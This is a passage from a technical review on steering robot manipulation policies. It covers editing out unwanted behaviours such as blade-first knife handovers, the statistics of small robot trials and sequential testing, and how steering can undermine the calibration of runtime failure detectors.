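The alternatives differ more in how easily an operator can change the chosen modes later. A mode input can take a new value at any time, although a switch halfway through a movement may fail for the same reasons a new instruction may. MoRE produces a separate set of weights for each choice of modes. Wang and colleagues made 14 edits of π0.5 to cover every selection of one, two or three of the four routes. Restoring the original only requires loading the old file, but someone has to store and validate every version. The published tests also cover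 only the edited task, so it is not known whether editing a VLA with many skills would make it lose some of the others.

Both methods need more preparation than steering by an instruction. MoRE requires mode labels, though about 100 labelled runs were enough on Push-T. Its classifier must also be able to recognise a mode before the robot has committed to it. A mode input requires labels or complete trajectories for the whole training set, when the developer may not yet know which differences will matter to users. For example, a policy trained with speed labels has no input for choosing which end of the knife points forward.

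A mode input gives the least protection against a mode that must never occur. Blade-first remains a fully trained behaviour, and one wrong input value can trigger it. MoRE reduces the frequency of the unwanted mode, almost to zero in some diffusion policies and by about half in the hardest comparison with π0.5. Filtered retraining came closest to removing the mode, but the retrained policies still finished by an unwanted route in 1% to 2.5% of Push-Pillars runs, even though they were trained on no demonstrations of that route.

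Counting ordinary rollouts may also overestimate how thoroughly an edit has removed a mode. Randomly sampled noise might no longer lead to blade-first handovers even though particular noise still does. Longhini and colleagues' mode discovery method could search the edited policy's noise for codes that bring the old behaviour back. A second test would fine-tune the edited policy briefly on an unrelated task and count the modes again, since developers often update a policy after deployment and an update might restore the old behaviour.

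## What a few dozen robot trials can show about a steered policy

Robot trials are slow because someone has to put every object back between them. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. That many trials are enough to detect a large effect of steering, but far too few to show that a steered robot will almost never do something dangerous.

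### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a robot succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, and its true success rate is $p$. Over many repetitions, $\hat p$ would vary around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The 95% Wilson interval contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. If all trials succeed, $\hat p=1$, and the condition is

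$$1-p\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by $1-p$ gives $1-p\le 3.84\,p/n$, and therefore

$$p\ge\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

| Trials, all successful | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72.2% to 100% |
| 20 | 83.9% to 100% |
| 26 | 87.1% to 100% |
| 50 | 92.9% to 100% |

The 26 successes in 26 trials on the UR10e arm are thus compatible with a failure rate of one in eight. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run from 100% to 100% here, which would absurdly rule out any chance of failure.

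### Ruling out a rare mode

If an unwanted mode occurs with probability $p$ per run, the chance of $n$ runs without it is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit $p$, this chance must be at most 5% at the limit itself:

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an event happens in less than 1% of runs takes 299 runs in which it never happens. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises this to 2,995 runs. At two minutes per run, including the reset, the tests would take about 10 and 100 hours. In general, $n$ runs without the event rule out rates above about $3/n$ at the same confidence level.

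Even a policy with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will often fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without an occurrence. A tester could plan from the start to allow one occurrence, but would then need 473 runs.

Extending a test from 299 runs to 473 when one occurrence turns up gives the policy a second chance to pass. If the policy's true rate is exactly 1%, this raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

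The numbers also depend on whether runs from different training seeds are pooled. Hao Wang and colleagues tested their weight edits in simulation with 150 runs per target mode, using 50 starting states for each of three training seeds. On Push-Wall, the unwanted mode never completed the task. For a single target mode, 150 runs with no such completion rule out an average rate above 2.0% across the three edited policies. Someone who deploys one of those policies can rely only on its own 50 runs, which rule out rates above 5.8%. In the knife handover, three of 20 runs ended blade-first, which gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 36% for the rate.

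### When 50 runs count for fewer

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that their conditions are a random sample of those in which the robot will work. Snyder and colleagues make the same assumption, which is hard to satisfy on a real robot. In one of their tests, a robot folded a towel from five starting arrangements, ten times each. If the arrangement alone determined the outcome, 50 successes would carry only as much information as five, and the lower limit would be 57% instead of 93%.

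Partial dependence costs less, but still a lot. If the outcomes of any two runs from the same arrangement have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 runs count for about

$$\frac{50}{1+9\times0.3}\approx13.5$$

independent ones. More arrangements with fewer repetitions are therefore better than the reverse. For a steered policy, the conditions to sample also include the modes that operators will request and the moments at which they will switch.

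### Why the base policy's record does not carry over

Even if a developer has thousands of runs of the base policy to rely on, they mostly cover the modes that the policy prefers. If the wanted mode accounts for 5% of the base policy's runs, a test of 300 runs would contain about 15 in that mode. Even if all 15 succeeded, the lower limit for the mode's success rate would be 80%.

The overall failure rate puts only a weak limit on the failure rate within one mode. If $F$ is a failure and $m$ the wanted mode,

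$$P(F\mid m)=\frac{P(F\text{ and }m)}{P(m)}\le\frac{P(F)}{P(m)}$$

A base policy that fails in 1% of all runs could fail in up to 20% of the runs in a mode that accounts for 5% of them, if all the failures occur in that mode. This limit applies only if steering selects among complete runs the base policy would have produced anyway. Gradient guidance and activation edits can create movements that the base policy would never make, so the base policy's failure rate puts no upper limit on how often these methods fail. The combination of policy, steering method, target and strength needs to be tested as a whole, and changing any of them calls for new tests.

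### Controls for a steering claim

A steering test needs a condition without steering, because the robot might have done the right thing anyway. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected activations recorded under the true instruction. They compared this with the empty instruction alone, using 50 episodes per condition. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the policy succeeded in 80% of episodes with the injection and 6% without it. On another set, it succeeded in 78% with the injection and 62% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.13$).

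Comparison with a random intervention of equal size tests whether the content of the intervention matters. This comparison is especially important when the target behaviour is easy to produce by accident. For example, many disturbances make a robot hesitate, so a random intervention might also appear to produce a "slow" mode.

The third control is to request the behaviour with a plain instruction and no steering, because typing a sentence is easier than editing activations. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' mug test, prompting alone accounted for 32 of the 60 percentage points by which steering increased handle grasps. Methods that insert an extra module also need a run with the module in place but no edit, since a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still disable the policy.

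The conditions should alternate during the day. Otherwise, a camera that slips in the afternoon affects only the condition tested last. The person scoring the runs should not know which condition each run belongs to.

### What to record besides the target behaviour

A robot can grasp a mug by its handle and still crush the mug, spill its contents or hit someone on the way. Evaluators should at least record whether the robot completed the task, its peak contact force, its highest speed near people, and how close it came to things it should not touch.

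Near misses are useful because they happen more often than accidents. If a blade comes within 10 cm of a hand in one run in ten and touches it in one run in 1,000, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one near miss and a 3% chance of including a contact. Counting near misses can reveal a dangerous steering method within an afternoon, but it can't replace the long test, because nobody knows beforehand how many near misses correspond to one accident.

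Researchers must also hold back some test scenes when they choose the intervention. Suppose a researcher tries ten steering strengths with ten trials each, and every strength has a true success rate of 50%. The highest measured success rate will still be 74% on average, through luck alone. Testing the chosen strength again in new trials removes this bias. If those trials also use new scenes, with the objects moved, they show whether the steering depends on the layout used for tuning.

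### Stopping a comparison early

A large difference between a steered policy and a control takes fewer runs to detect, but the researcher doesn't know the size of the difference in advance. In a conventional test, the researcher fixes the number of runs beforehand. Adding runs because the result was unclear and then testing again raises the risk of a false positive, as in the example with 299 and 473 runs.

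Snyder and colleagues' STEP method lets the researcher check the results after every trial. The researcher first chooses a maximum number of trials, $N_{\max}$, and an acceptable risk $\alpha$ of declaring one policy better when it isn't. A computer then works out whether to stop at each possible pair of success counts after each trial. By default, each trial adds $\alpha/N_{\max}$ to a risk budget, or 0.01% for $\alpha=5\%$ and 500 trials, and the computer makes the stopping region as large as the accumulated budget allows. The calculation covers the worst case, in which both policies have the same success rate, whatever that rate is.

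| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56%, 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59%, 68% | undecided after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68%, 76% | undecided after 100 |
| Eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40%, 56% | 131 |
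| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0%, 3% | 225 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from maximums of 50, 200 and 500 trials, so allowing for a longer test added few trials when the difference was large. The real-robot tests used $\alpha=5\%$ and the simulated ones 1%. For the carrot tasks, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy, ten times the usual number.

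An undecided test does not mean that the policies are equally good, a point that matters for the common claim that steering leaves task completion unchanged. Such a claim needs a test of its own, in which the researcher tries to reject the hypothesis that steering lowers completion by at least some margin $m$. If both policies really complete a share $p$ of their runs, the usual approximation for the number of runs per policy is

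$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{m^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false claim and an 80% chance of establishing a true one. With $p=95\%$ and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is about 235.

Comparing steering with several controls doesn't always require a stricter threshold. If the claim is that steering beats all three controls, a false claim requires a false positive in at least one comparison. Testing each comparison at 5% therefore keeps the overall risk of a false claim at 5%. Snyder and colleagues divided the risk among three tasks when they tested whether one policy was better on every task, which was stricter than necessary. Dividing the risk is necessary when beating any one control would count as success.

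STEP works only with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the robot completed the task in the wanted mode or whether force stayed below 20 newtons. Comparing average forces requires a different test.

### Alarms while the robot is running

Since no practical number of trials can rule out rare failures, a robot may also need a detector that stops it when a run is going wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector for diffusion and flow-matching policies that learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a flow network learns to turn familiar observations into random noise. The failure score is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of the noise distribution, which is large for unfamiliar observations. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds per step, while an earlier method that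 compares 256 sampled action chunks takes 1.45 seconds.

FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, taking the best score for each test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. If both shares were 74% and 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the detector would raise 37 correct alarms and 247 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

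*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs that takes the policy's last-layer activations as input. When a VLA is failing, these activations tend to fall in the same region across tasks, so a small network trained on successes and failures from some tasks can detect failures in others. On unseen simulated tasks, the detector gave the failed run a higher failure score than the successful one in about 78% of pairs. It also worked on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and took less than a millisecond per step.

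Another signal is how much small changes to the policy's weights change its output. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, run π0.5 alongside four slightly altered copies and measure how much their action chunks disagree. All five use the same input noise, so the disagreement doesn't simply reflect a choice between modes, as disagreement between ordinary samples can. Balanced accuracy at detecting failures was 90% on one set of tasks with moved objects but 61% on another, where guessing would score 50%. A detector's average accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy in a particular new setting.

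### What the conformal guarantee covers

Most of these detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which Yuan and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask for help. Here it works on whole runs. Let $s_t$ be the failure score at step $t$ and $\mu_t$ its average over one set of successful runs. For each of $n$ further successful runs, the calibration finds the largest excess over that average:

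$$E=\max_t\,(s_t-\mu_t)$$

It then sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and sets $q$ to the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The robot raises an alarm when $s_t>\mu_t+q$. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that their order carries no information, its $E$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, so the chance of a false alarm at any time during the run is at most $\alpha$. With 50 calibration runs and $\alpha=5\%$, $q$ is the 49th smallest value. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs and a 1% limit at least 99, because with fewer runs the position would exceed $n$. FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a refined version in which the distance between the average and the threshold also varies over time.

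This guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore set two targets for their detector, VLA-TuG. At most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs may trigger an alarm, and at least a share $\beta$ of failed runs must trigger one before the failure happens. Their procedure accepts a threshold only if the calibration data show, with a chosen confidence, that it meets both targets.

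The second target requires recordings of failures, with the moment of failure marked. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of failures takes at least 29 failed runs, with a timely alarm in every one. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes at least 299 failed runs, again with a timely alarm in every one. A policy that fails in 5% of its runs would need almost 6,000 runs to produce that many failures.

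On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG met both targets every time the procedure accepted a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other detectors. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for the others. VLA-TuG is clearly better, but its guarantee is also unreliable on tasks that differ from those used for calibration.

Xu and colleagues saw the same problem on real robots. They calibrated FAIL-Detect in the usual scenes, then tested it with a crumpled towel and an added blue spatula, or with a towel of a new colour. Most versions of the detector did worse in the new scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Even the robot's successful runs were slower and jerkier in these scenes. Calibrating with successful runs from the new scenes helped.

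More varied calibration data can help too. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration of a SAFE detector. On a real arm with π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. The detector scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, some of them poor, so a well-chosen threshold might do better.

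### How steering can break the guarantee

A detector calibrated on the base policy's runs may be unreliable on the steered policy, even if the scene and task stay the same. Steering changes how often each mode occurs, and the detector's guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all modes. If 5% of the successful calibration runs are in the wanted mode, a detector that raises an alarm in all of those runs and no others has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Steering the robot into that mode would raise the rate to 100%.

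Activation steering can also change the detector's input directly. SAFE takes its input from the last layer, and VLA-TuG from the vision-language part of the policy. Steering a layer before the one the detector uses may move these activations towards the region associated with failure while the robot works normally, or away from it while the robot is failing. Steering a later layer doesn't change the detector's input until the robot's movement changes the camera images.

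Steering the speed causes a different problem, because most of these thresholds vary with time. At step 60, for example, a slow robot may still be approaching an object that the robots in the calibration runs had already picked up, so the detector would compare its score with a threshold set for a later stage of the task. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter execution speed. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a time-varying threshold, calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks.

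The most serious error is in the labels. Training a detector on task success labels a completed blade-first handover as a success, so the detector won't learn to flag it. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes a second check, in which a vision-language model separates harmless anomalies from real failures. This could prevent false alarms in a rare but acceptable mode, but it could also dismiss a correct alarm if the model doesn't classify the unwanted mode as a failure.

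The remedy is to recalibrate the alarm threshold on successful runs of the steered policy, separately for each combination of mode and steering setting, and to count runs that complete the task in an unwanted mode as failures. A false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 19 successful runs per combination, and a stable threshold requires more.

Part of the original guarantee still holds if steering stays off until the detector raises an alarm. The robot runs the base policy until then, so the limit on false alarms still applies to the first alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues connect VLA-TuG to steering in this way and report higher success rates on real robots. They also list two earlier steering methods whose triggers have a conformal limit on one type of error. But a higher success rate doesn't show that later alarms are reliable, because steering has changed the robot's movements and perhaps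 the detector's input. To measure that reliability, evaluators would have to leave the detector running after steering starts and count its subsequent false alarms and missed failures.
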